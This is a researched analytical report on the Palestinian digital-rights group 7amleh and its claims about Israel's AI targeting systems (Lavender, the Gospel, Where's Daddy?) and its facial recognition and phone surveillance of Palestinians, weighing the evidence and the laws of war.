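# 7amleh on AI-driven targeting and surveillance in the Gaza war

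## 7amleh and the targeting systems reported in Gaza

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to information as they apply to digital technology. The 7 in its name stands for an Arabic h. Nadim Nashif founded the organisation and runs it as executive director, according to *Nadim Nashif*, a conference biography from International Media Support. NGO Monitor, a group critical of organisations of this kind, reports in its profile *7amleh* that the organisation dates from 2013 and had an income of 4.4 million shekels in 2022, with donors that include Switzerland, Norway, Germany and the Open Society Foundation.

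Before October 2023, 7amleh worked mostly on online speech and safety. Index on Censorship, which gave it an award for digital activism in 2020, credited it with working on amendments to the Palestinian Authority's cybercrimes law, producing the first digital security manual in Arabic, and bringing digital training into Palestinian schools. 7amleh came to military technology through surveillance. In May 2023 its annual conference, the Palestine Digital Activism Forum, drew more than 1,500 participants and included a panel on the militarisation of digital spaces. Mona Shtaya of 7amleh argued there that Israel tests tactics and software on Palestinians and then exports them. Another panellist, who wrote Human Rights Watch's account, *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons*, warned that Israel was moving towards autonomous weapons, and pointed to its drones and the remote-controlled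 gun turrets it had recently installed in Hebron and Bethlehem.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel responded by bombing and then invading Gaza. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Israeli military officials had long disputed the ministry's figures but reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026).

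7amleh applied its existing methods to the war. It publishes research reports, an annual report and shorter papers, such as its briefing on digital rights since 7 October, and it lobbies. According to its mid-year report (7amleh, 2026), in the first half of 2026 it met members of the European Parliament, held a side event at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva and trained 1,131 people in digital safety. It gathers some of its evidence itself. It interviewed 15 residents and ran a survey for a report on surveillance in East Jerusalem, and its monitoring project logged more than 1,350 cases of online censorship in the first nine months of the war. On military targeting, it relies on other sources. *Palestinian Digital Rights, Genocide, and Big Tech Accountability* (2024) introduced the systems as Israel's "purported" use of AI and cited a statement by UN experts.

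Its main publications on AI, surveillance and the war are these:

- 19 December 2023: *Israel's Surveillance Industry and Human Rights*
- September 2024: *Palestinian Digital Rights, Genocide, and Big Tech Accountability*
- 10 December 2024: *Intensification of Surveillance in East Jerusalem Since October 2023*
- 29 January 2025: *Hashtag Palestine 2024*
- February 2026: *Hashtag Palestine*, the next annual report
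- March 2026: *EU Funding & Exports of High-risk AI Systems* (short title)
- 23 June 2026: *Digital Domination: AI, Surveillance, and Digital Power in Palestine and Beyond*, a book published with Birzeit University

### What +972 Magazine reported

Most of what the public knows about the targeting systems comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which the news site +972 Magazine published with its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. For *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023, Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. *‘Lavender’*, published on 3 April 2024, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked with AI-generated targets themselves. The figures for people marked, time spent on review, errors and permitted civilian deaths all come from these anonymous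 sources.

They described a shortage of targets. In earlier wars the army bombed the private homes of only a few dozen senior commanders, and for each one an officer had to cross-check the evidence of rank, find the home, and establish that the person was in it. After 7 October the army decided to treat all members of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people, as targets regardless of rank. There was also pressure from above. Ben Daniel, drawing on the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, described a cabinet meeting two days into the war at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

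**The Gospel** (Habsora in Hebrew) processes more intelligence than any human staff could read and recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, including the homes of people the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Staff in a target division that the army set up in 2019 then work through a checklist for each site. The resulting file includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill, and a general order sets how many deaths are acceptable. Under "Collateral Damage 5", officers may attack any target whose file shows five or fewer expected civilian deaths. Someone looks at each target before the attack but, as a former officer put it, "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

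It is much less clear how the software picks one building over another. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the tools using official statements, press reports, interviews and data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. It thought the Gospel probably relies on the same kind of machine learning as Lavender, but it had less information about the Gospel.

The Gospel's existence is not disputed, since the military itself presented it in a statement of 2 November 2023 as a means of producing targets quickly, and a senior intelligence official promised great damage to the enemy and little to non-combatants. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the army's AI target machine produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year. By 10 November 2023 the army had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a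 day, compared with at most 6,231 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. At the rate Kochavi gave, the machine would have produced only 3,500 of those 15,000 targets. Either it had become far faster by 2023 or most of the targets came from elsewhere, and the public figures do not show which.

**Lavender** uses the surveillance data that Israel holds on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100. Officers decide how high the rating must be before a person counts as a potential target. Developers first give the software data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It identifies characteristics that those people share, then looks for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. The book lists phone contacts, photographs, social media connections and battlefield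 information as suitable inputs. In its examples, a person's rating rises if they are in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often change phones or addresses.

Human Rights Watch identified Lavender's likely method as "positive unlabeled learning". An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of both militants and confirmed civilians, but in this method only militants are labelled and everyone else's status is unknown. Human Rights Watch objected that the process rests largely on guesswork. That is a harsh judgement of the method, which is standard where confirmed negative examples are hard to get, but it works well only if the labelled examples resemble the people it has to find. There are two reasons to doubt that they did. A source who worked with the training team told +972 Magazine that the examples included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry,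 which would teach the software to treat civilian patterns of communication as suspicious. A senior officer, "B.", said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, the people it now wanted Lavender to find.

B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. The number depended on the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets.

The error rate of about 10% comes from a check roughly two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, after which the army approved its general use. Applied to all 37,000 people on the list, that rate would mean about 3,700 were marked wrongly. This estimate is rough at best, because the check used a loose definition of "operative" and a lower threshold for marking people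 would normally produce more mistakes. The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, not the number attacked. The officers said that those marked by mistake included police, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track marked people to their homes. The army's surveillance systems link each person to a family house. The program follows thousands of people at once and sends an alert when one of them arrives home, and an officer then marks the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. It also judged mobile phone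 location unsuitable for guiding strikes, because the usual ways of locating a phone are not precise enough and people in a war swap, lend and lose their phones.

For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the only check the human officer had to make on the person's identity was whether the target was a man, on the reasoning that the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The officer could usually tell from a voice. B. estimated spending about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". That estimate covers only B.'s own practice. The testimony about what officers checked is more damaging, because confirming that a target is male, however long it takes, will not reveal that the software has wrongly marked a civilian man.

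An officer also had to compare the expected civilian deaths with the permitted number. For each junior militant, one source put that number at 15 and another at 20. B. remembered it falling to five after the first week and then rising again. For senior commanders, the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths, and about 300 in the strike that killed the brigade commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October 2023. The American general Peter Gersten has said that in the campaign against Islamic State the permitted number for a low-level commander was usually zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

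The officers disagree about how long these practices lasted. One, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said the tracking lists did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. A third served under the permissive casualty limits for most of a tour of duty. Their accounts leave it unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

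### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian, which had seen the officers' testimony before publication. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said information systems help analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's stricter directives.

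The military said it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, never by category, and does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said that unguided bombs are standard equipment in developed armed forces, that onboard systems calculate their release point, and that most of its munitions are precision-guided. It flatly denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians and using those civilians as human shields. The six officers partly agreed with this accusation, but said the strikes on family homes mostly hit houses where there was no military activity.

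The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing what its directives require and the officers were describing what happened in the target rooms. Both can be accurate if staff did not follow the directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also noted that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides do contradict each other on casualty limits, where the officers reported fixed numbers for whole classes of people and the military denied having any.

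The military's denial that it uses predictive AI is hard to reconcile with its own earlier statements. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, which rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. The officer also stressed that humans make the final decision. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The talk is good on-the-record evidence, from a named unit, that the scoring existed. Accounts of how officers used the scores after October 2023 rest on anonymous testimony, which, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out, outsiders cannot fully test unless the military opens its systems to them.

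Further testimony came in September 2026, when *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, premiered in Venice. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The Guardian produced the film, which draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence insiders, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Israeli leaders dismissed it as an invented story that defames the country, according to a Guardian editorial reprinted in Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026). Twenty-four sources are much harder to dismiss than six, but the film is not an independent check on the original investigations, because it builds on them and one of its directors worked on them.

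### The legal terms

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, bear on these claims.

Distinction means that an attacker may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An attacker may strike a rocket launcher in a field but not the bakery across the road, even if the launcher's crew buys bread there. The law presumes that a person is a civilian, which is why a 10% error rate matters.

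Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a large arms depot may be lawful even though the blast will probably kill a passer-by, but bringing down a full block of flats to kill one foot soldier would be very hard to defend. The test depends on what the commander expected beforehand, so the permitted numbers of 15 or 20 civilian deaths are better evidence than the death toll of any single strike.

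Precautions are the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. If a fighter sleeps at home with six relatives but walks alone to a guard post every morning, and the attack can wait, the attacker should strike when he is alone. The law does not forbid attacking a commander at home, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged, but all three rules still apply there. The organization concluded that Israeli forces would have broken the laws of war if officers acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny, as reported, and civilians were harmed.

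Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? are decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a human formally makes the decision. They are not autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. An autonomous drone, for example, could circle over an area, match a vehicle to a stored profile and dive on it with no new order. The treaty on autonomous weapons that campaigners were calling for at 7amleh's forum in May 2023 might therefore not cover the three systems. Human Rights Watch, which has long sought such a treaty, argued that they still raise similar problems, because officers cannot check how the software reached a result and are inclined to trust it anyway.

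## 7amleh's argument that AI has automated killing

In its September 2024 brief, 7amleh gave a chapter to AI, data and automation in the war. The argument comes down to four steps:

1. Israel's mass surveillance of Palestinians supplies the data.
2. Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? turn the data into targets at great speed.
3. As the software does more of the work, people check less of it.
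4. The result is indiscriminate killing that breaks international humanitarian law.

7amleh wrote that such systems had "automated mass killings in Gaza". When it later released *Hashtag Palestine 2024* (2025), it described Lavender and the Gospel as tools for "targeting civilians without real human intervention". With *Hashtag Palestine 2025* (2026), it warned that Gaza risks becoming a "testing ground" for AI-assisted warfare.

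7amleh relies heavily on others' work here. Only two of the chapter's 50 footnotes cite its own research, both to its 2023 report on the surveillance industry. Of the nine footnotes in the passage on the three systems, six cite the two +972 Magazine investigations and three cite UN documents. One of those documents is the UN experts' statement of 15 April 2024, which came out 12 days after the Lavender story. The experts had probably read the same articles, so their statement adds authority but little new evidence. An advocacy group may reasonably build on journalism that it cites openly, but 7amleh's case on targeting depends on the testimony of +972 Magazine's anonymous officers and whatever others have found out since.

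### Data and speed

The claim about data is the least disputed part of the argument. Human Rights Watch also concluded that the tools apparently depend on systematic surveillance of everyone in Gaza. Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, thinks the army's intelligence there is about as close to perfect as modern war allows. 7amleh overstates the point by conflating facial recognition at checkpoints with targeting. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, says only that Lavender may take in facial data.

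A large dataset can still be inaccurate. Human Rights Watch also examined a tool that tracked more than a million mobile phones early in the war to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. In May 2024 it found what looks like data from this tool in the source code of the army's public evacuation website. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. An officer who relied on them could mistake a block full of displaced families for a nearly empty one. Sylvia, writing before Human Rights Watch published this, saw no reason to doubt the army's estimates of civilian deaths. The old census figures are a reason to doubt those estimates, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the figures.

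Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing in the international law blog Opinio Juris, calculated from the army's own announcements that the air force hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. How much of this speed came from software is less clear. Many of the earliest strikes probably hit targets the army had identified before the war, since Sylvia reported that it apparently turned to targets of opportunity as those ran out.

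Sylvia concluded that the IDF used its AI systems to expand and hasten its targeting at the expense of accuracy. A model of this kind attaches a probability to each identification, so a cautious army could set a high threshold, look for corroboration from other sources and cancel doubtful strikes. Sylvia had earlier argued that the Gospel played only a limited role, but changed this view at least in part after the Lavender reports raised further doubts.

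### How much people checked

The officers quoted by +972 Magazine described people approving strikes after a glance, which is very different from nobody reviewing them. 7amleh's phrase "without real human intervention" is defensible if "real" means careful, but its references to "automated" killing and to "the AI program's decisions" are not, because even in the most damning testimony a person made the decision.

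The nominal check matters for blame because it involves an officer who had a duty to verify the target and, if the testimony is right, did not. If software had acted alone, lawyers would have to argue about whether anyone had broken the law.

The army denies that the checks are nominal. In a statement that it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that after an analyst checks a suggestion from the Gospel, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Two Israeli academics, Mimran and Dahan (2024), offered a similar defence early in the war. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, they called the tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process, as Elliott reported. In their account, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". According to an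 article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, these advisers verify the facts as well as the law.

However, a tool's place in the process does not establish how much it determines the final choice of targets. Mimran has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject machine-proposed targets and send them back, and it would help a great deal to know how often. The tools would really be preliminary if reviewers rejected a third of the proposals, but they would in effect determine the targets if reviewers rejected only one in a thousand.

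Elliott doubted that the later stages could have worked properly in the first week. Mimran estimated that the army's Southern Command had at most 50 lawyers, and from that Elliott guessed that about ten were on duty for targeting at any one time. At 36 targets an hour, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. That is short for a decision to bomb a home, but much longer than the 20 seconds that one officer reported spending. More time for legal review would not have corrected a bad identification if an analyst had already wrongly recorded the man as a militant in the file the lawyer received.

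Cox, a former US military lawyer who had taken part in thousands of such reviews, commented under Elliott's article that an army need not have a lawyer read every file. Cox called it good practice in a counter-insurgency but often impossible in large-scale combat, and warned against treating unnamed sources as fact. Elliott answered that on 8 October the army had no troops inside Gaza who needed urgent air support, so it could have taken longer over most of these targets. Cox is right that the law does not require a lawyer to read every file. But Elliott's answer is still good, because the law does require feasible precautions, and delay was feasible for any target that posed no immediate threat.

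### Deaths and the error rate

7amleh cited the death toll from the war's first six weeks, 14,800 people including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women, as evidence of what the software had done. It took the figure from a UN update of 25 November 2023, which is closer to seven weeks into the war. The toll cannot show what the software did, because it counts people killed by any means, including fighters and people killed in strikes on targets the army had already stored. It also includes deaths from before the army approved Lavender for general use, about two weeks into the war. But about two thirds of the dead were women or children, so the campaign was killing mostly people who were not fighters, however the army chose its targets.

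The civilian toll of a bombing campaign is roughly the number of attacks multiplied by the civilians killed in each. Targeting software mainly raises the number of attacks. Commanders decide how many civilian deaths to accept, which bomb to use and whether to wait until the target's family is out. An analyst quoted in the NZ Herald similarly argued that the IDF seemed to have lowered its standard for acceptable civilian casualties, and that the speed of the systems then raised the total. The IDF replied that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. Outsiders could test that claim only by comparing strikes made with and without the tools, and the army holds the records. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch placed responsibility with people, saying "those are human decisions" in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

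7amleh's chapter leaves out Lavender's widely quoted error rate of about 10%. That rate implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, but it doesn't show how many of those 3,700 the army attacked. If the army attacked 10,000 people from the list and the errors were evenly spread, about 1,000 of those attacked would have been wrongly marked.

The law of war sets no acceptable error rate, so an error rate does not decide whether an attack was lawful. A commander can make an honest mistake after a careful check, and can also break the law by bombing a real militant without checking. The 10% error rate matters because the army knew about it, and an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong has good reason to check every name carefully.

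The permitted civilian deaths could also matter far more than the misidentifications. Suppose the air force bombs 100 suspected junior militants at home, under the reported limit of 15 civilian deaths each. At a 10% error rate, ten of the targets are the wrong men. The limit also allows up to 1,500 bystanders to die, even if Lavender makes no mistakes. That figure is the permitted maximum rather than an estimate of actual deaths, but a campaign against only the software's accuracy would miss most of the danger.

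### Armed quadcopters

7amleh made its most literal claim about automation in a passage on small armed drones. It wrote that models such as the Matrice 600 and the Lanius search buildings autonomously, identify people and carry out missions "with minimal human intervention", and called them autonomous weapons. But the same passage reported a February 2024 press release in which the Israeli manufacturer Elbit Systems said the drones detect, classify and track people by themselves but need a human to authorise a strike. A drone that needs human authorisation to strike is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. 7amleh was also inconsistent in its terms, writing "semi-autonomous drones" in the brief's introduction and "autonomous weapons" in the AI chapter while citing the same report by Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor both times.

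The manufacturer has good reason to stress human control, and its press release does not prove how soldiers use the weapon. The release is also weak evidence for 7amleh's argument. It announced a product launch at the Singapore Airshow three months after the British-Palestinian surgeon Ghassan Abu Sitta described drones firing single bullets at people around Gaza's hospitals, so it cannot establish what those drones were able to do.

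Euro-Med documented serious cases in which drones directly targeted civilians, including children and elderly people. Such shootings don't require autonomy, because a soldier can steer a quadcopter, see a person through its camera and fire. If the person is plainly a civilian, that is a clearer breach of the principle of distinction than a machine's error would be. 7amleh's passage would be stronger without the word "autonomous".

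### The law, strike by strike

7amleh asserted in its AI chapter that the killing was indiscriminate and unlawful, but it did not go through the legal rules until the next chapter, on communications blackouts. In the core legal sense, an indiscriminate attack is one not directed at a specific military objective. The officers described strikes on particular men in particular houses, so the word fits only in its wider sense, which includes attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm.

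Human Rights Watch supplied much of the missing analysis. On distinction, it judged Lavender's method inadequate for identifying lawful targets, because an algorithm derives the signs of suspicion from the data, and those signs may have nothing to do with the legal definition of a fighter. Scoring a whole population for suspicion also pushes officers away from presuming that people are civilians. The training labels may make this worse. The military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and a model trained on such broad definitions would learn to flag people who have never fought.

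On precautions, Human Rights Watch cited studies in which people kept trusting automated output despite contrary evidence. Sylvia responded to the army's habit of citing its precision munitions. A guided 2,000-pound bomb is precise in that it is likely to hit the building the crew aims at, but it has a lethal radius of hundreds of metres.

The reported casualty limits matter to the question of proportionality. A fixed limit is not unlawful in itself, and the United States used one in Iraq and Afghanistan. It becomes a problem when a commander relies on the limit instead of weighing the particular strike, which Sylvia thought likely given the number of strikes. For some of the Gospel's targets, the problem arises before proportionality is even considered. Intelligence analysts have told journalists that the army attacked "power targets", large civilian structures, to shock residents into putting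 pressure on Hamas. The law of war has no such category, and better software would not make those buildings lawful targets.

Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how officers combined them with other intelligence. The army did not answer detailed questions that the organization sent in May 2024. In a separate statement, Human Rights Watch (2024) therefore called for impartial investigations into whether, and to what extent, the tools had unlawfully contributed to civilian deaths. This position is much more guarded than 7amleh's and, on the public evidence, sounder.

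Ben Daniel, writing in +972 Magazine in November 2026, questioned whether reviewing strikes one at a time can work, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. A thousand strikes that each kill 15 civilians kill 15,000 people, but an officer who approves each one against a limit of 15 never has to consider the total. Greater accuracy may not help, because it can become a reason to attack more often. Ben Daniel claims that as Israeli bombs became more precise, they unintentionally killed more people.

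This is a better argument than the one in 7amleh's brief, because it does not depend on the software deciding anything. It is less convincing as a criticism of the law. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians for one foot soldier is very hard to defend on its own, so honest strike-by-strike review would have stopped many of the attacks that Ben Daniel describes. The argument is strongest when an army carries out thousands of strikes that a careful lawyer would approve individually, such as ones that each kill two bystanders along with a senior commander.

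Ben Daniel also argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. But the essay's opening scene suggests that the government might have bombed just as heavily with a worse list of targets. Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings," when the chief of staff told him that the army had too few approved targets.

Abraham and Szor (2026), who made the film *NAZA*, put even more weight on human intention. In *‘NAZA’*, they concluded from their 24 interviews that the killing of civilians was premeditated. One officer told them that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the strike anyway. They wrote that in many cases the target turned out not to be there.

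The film's critics dispute the inference. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, Gabriel Colodro argued that calculating collateral damage is not in itself evidence that an army targets civilians. Commanders have to estimate the harm to limit it, for instance by attacking a building from the side that faces open ground. Colodro also noted that, in Abraham's own 2024 reporting, a strike on a person marked by Lavender still depended on a collateral damage check. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubted that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they described, although one officer says he gave the clearance himself.

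Colodro is right that the calculation alone proves nothing, since an army that skipped it would be breaking the law. The number that commanders accepted once they had it is what matters. But the film is also hard to reconcile with the idea of automated killing. If officers knew who was in the house and approved the strike because they wanted destruction, human judgment was still part of the process, and stricter review by the same officers would have saved few people.

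7amleh's "testing ground" warning is about what other armies will take from Gaza. The organisation had already noted in 2024 that Israel was not among the 50 states that had endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military AI. But a test is only useful if someone records the results, and +972 Magazine's sources said the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. Sylvia found no sign that it was trying to learn from its errors. A later article for IEMed (2025), the European Institute of the Mediterranean, again listed the lack of such assessments among the concerns about the systems. Without that feedback, a model repeats its mistakes and may get worse as conditions change. An army that copied the Israeli systems would know that they produce targets quickly but would have very little evidence of how often the targets were right.

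## Facial recognition and mass surveillance of Palestinians

Much of 7amleh's case against Israeli surveillance would hold even if the surveillance had never led to an airstrike, because soldiers also use cameras and intercepted calls to decide who may walk down a street and whom to arrest.

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Engineers train the software to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The software then measures how similar two templates are, and the operator decides how similar they must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold flags fewer people by mistake but misses more of the people the operator is looking for.

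Verification software compares a face with a single photograph, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against their passport. Identification software compares a face with every record in a database, and each extra record adds another chance of a mistake. As a hypothetical example, if one comparison in a million between two different people gives a false match, the passport gate will accept about one impostor in a million, but a camera that checks every passer-by against 10,000 wanted people will wrongly flag about one passer-by in 100.

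A facial recognition system that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms when it scans a whole population, because few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people walk past a camera and the army is looking for 500 of them. If the software finds all 500 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 people, then about two in three flags are wrong. If the same software scanned only 1,000 people, 500 of them wanted, it would probably raise at most one false alarm.

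### The West Bank and East Jerusalem

Amnesty International's 2023 report *Automated Apartheid* describes three linked systems in the West Bank. Wolf Pack is a database of Palestinians that holds details such as where they live, who their relatives are and whether the authorities want them for questioning. Blue Wolf is an app that lets soldiers photograph a Palestinian and call up that person's record on a phone or tablet. Red Wolf scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron. It compares each face with records that cover only Palestinians, adds any new ones to the database, and signals to the soldier whether the person may pass.

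Red Wolf controls who may pass, so it can keep a person from going home simply because it does not find their record, even if no one suspects them of anything. It also treats neighbours differently, since the Israeli settlers in the same part of Hebron are not in the database. The army would not discuss its capabilities, but said that it carries out necessary security and intelligence operations and tries to limit the disruption to Palestinians' daily lives.

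The authorities installed a camera network called Mabat 2000 in East Jerusalem in 2000 and have upgraded it since. Amnesty's researchers mapped the visible cameras and found one or two every five metres in the Old City, according to Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024). The count does not show how many of the cameras feed facial recognition software, because nobody can tell that from the street.

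7amleh and Amnesty International are not fully independent sources on these systems, because 7amleh sat on the advisory committee for Amnesty's research. Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli army veterans, also gave Amnesty data. Its involvement makes the account more credible, because some of the veterans had worked with the systems.

Before Amnesty published, 7amleh's director had pointed to reports that the army gave soldiers prizes for photographing the most Palestinian civilians for Blue Wolf. His article, *How Israel turned Palestine into a surveillance tech dystopia* (Nashif, 2021), also called on other countries to stand up to Israeli surveillance. The prizes are telling evidence that the system was meant to collect faces broadly, because an army looking for particular suspects would have no reason to reward soldiers for the number of people they photographed.

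In September 2023, 7amleh issued a statement on a bill that would let the Israeli police use facial recognition cameras in public places. Ministers presented the cameras as a response to violent crime, which was then killing record numbers of Palestinian citizens of Israel. Protecting this community, which is also the one the cameras would most likely watch, is a serious reason. It is a much stronger reason to search for named suspects after a killing than to scan everyone in a town square.

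Three months later, 7amleh published its report on how the surveillance industry affects Palestinians and people in other countries. The report drew on scholarly writing, policy briefs and earlier research rather than new fieldwork. 7amleh argued that spyware, the harvesting of social media data and facial recognition together erode the rights to privacy, assembly, movement and expression.

### Cameras on Gaza's evacuation routes

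The New York Times reported on 27 March 2024 that the Israeli army was running a facial recognition programme in Gaza. Soldiers had set up cameras at checkpoints on the main roads that Palestinians used to flee south after the army ordered them to leave. An Israeli officer said the aim was to create a "hit list" of people who had taken part in the attack of 7 October. The programme used software from the Israeli company Corsight, which advertised that its technology could identify people with less than half of their face visible.

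The newspaper cited Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet, as an example of a mistake. Soldiers called him out of the crowd at a checkpoint in November 2023. He said they beat and interrogated him, then returned him to Gaza two days later without explanation. Israeli intelligence officials told the newspaper that the software had matched him to a list of wanted people, but he denied any link to Hamas.

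The military declined to discuss its activity in Gaza but told the newspaper that it carries out necessary operations while making significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people. Corsight declined to comment.

In its 2024 brief, 7amleh repeated this reporting without including either reply. It also made the claim stronger, writing that the technology "frequently" flagged uninvolved civilians as wanted militants, while the newspaper had quoted one officer as saying that this happened at times. The difference matters because nobody has published an error rate for the programme. "Frequently" may be right, since the system was scanning a large and mostly civilian population, but the testimony does not establish it.

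7amleh objected that the army built a database of people without their knowledge or consent, that false matches led to wrongful detention and interrogation, and that the programme dehumanised Palestinians by treating them as "mere data points".

Security is a serious argument for scanning people without their consent. Fighters from the 7 October attack could have been hiding among the people walking south, and the army was searching for the hostages. No army asks for consent before it looks for suspects at a checkpoint, and the Fourth Geneva Convention allows the parties to a war to take necessary measures of control and security. But that justifies only the search. The army could compare each face with a list of suspects and delete the template if nothing matched. Catching the attackers does not require a lasting record of every family that passed, and the families could not refuse, because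 the army had told them to take that road.

The army could fairly answer that soldiers without cameras also detain the wrong people, and perhaps more of them. Facial recognition would be an improvement if it led to fewer and better-founded arrests. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how many people the cameras flagged, how many of those the soldiers detained, and how many they later released. The harm of a false match also depends heavily on what soldiers do next, since a second look at an identity card takes a few minutes, whereas Abu Toha lost two days.

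The charge of dehumanisation is harder to assess, because any register, including a hospital's, turns people into data. The charge is more convincing when applied to the Blue Wolf prizes than to a checkpoint search for suspects.

7amleh also said the surveillance breaks international law, but it gave little legal argument. It attributed a warning about people "being targeted, arrested, facing ill-treatment" to a 2020 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, but its footnote leads to a December 2021 article in the committee's journal. The warning is about possible consequences of surveillance, so it supports a demand for safeguards better than a finding that Israel has broken the law.

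There is little outside pressure for such safeguards. Global Voices noted that Israel signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights in 2024. The treaty excludes national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it would do little to restrict an army's use of surveillance cameras.

### Listening to phone calls

Campaigners have paid much more attention to facial recognition than to voice surveillance. 7amleh was among more than 170 organisations that called for a global ban on facial recognition, but intercepted calls have prompted no similar campaign, as Al-Khatib, Bishara and colleagues note in *Digital Domination* (2026). Sarah Fathallah wrote the book's chapter on voice surveillance to address this gap for the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza.

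Fathallah used a method she called "scavenging". She collected press reports, public documents and the work of civil society groups, mostly in English and Arabic, and traced the data from interception through storage and analysis to use. She did not claim to give the full picture. The chapter is a careful synthesis, but many of its central claims come from the same small group of reporters at +972 Magazine and the Guardian, so it does not independently confirm their work.

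There is strong evidence that Israel can intercept Palestinians' phone calls. Palestinian mobile networks depend on Israeli infrastructure, and Israel controls the radio spectrum and must approve imported equipment. It long kept Palestinian operators on older mobile technology, which is easier to tap. Spyware can also be used to intercept calls. In 2021 the rights group Front Line Defenders found Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the phones of six Palestinian human rights defenders, and laboratories at the University of Toronto and Amnesty confirmed the finding. The claim that Israel plants a bug in every phone imported into Gaza through the Kerem Shalom crossing is much weaker, because it rests on the account of one former intelligence soldier.

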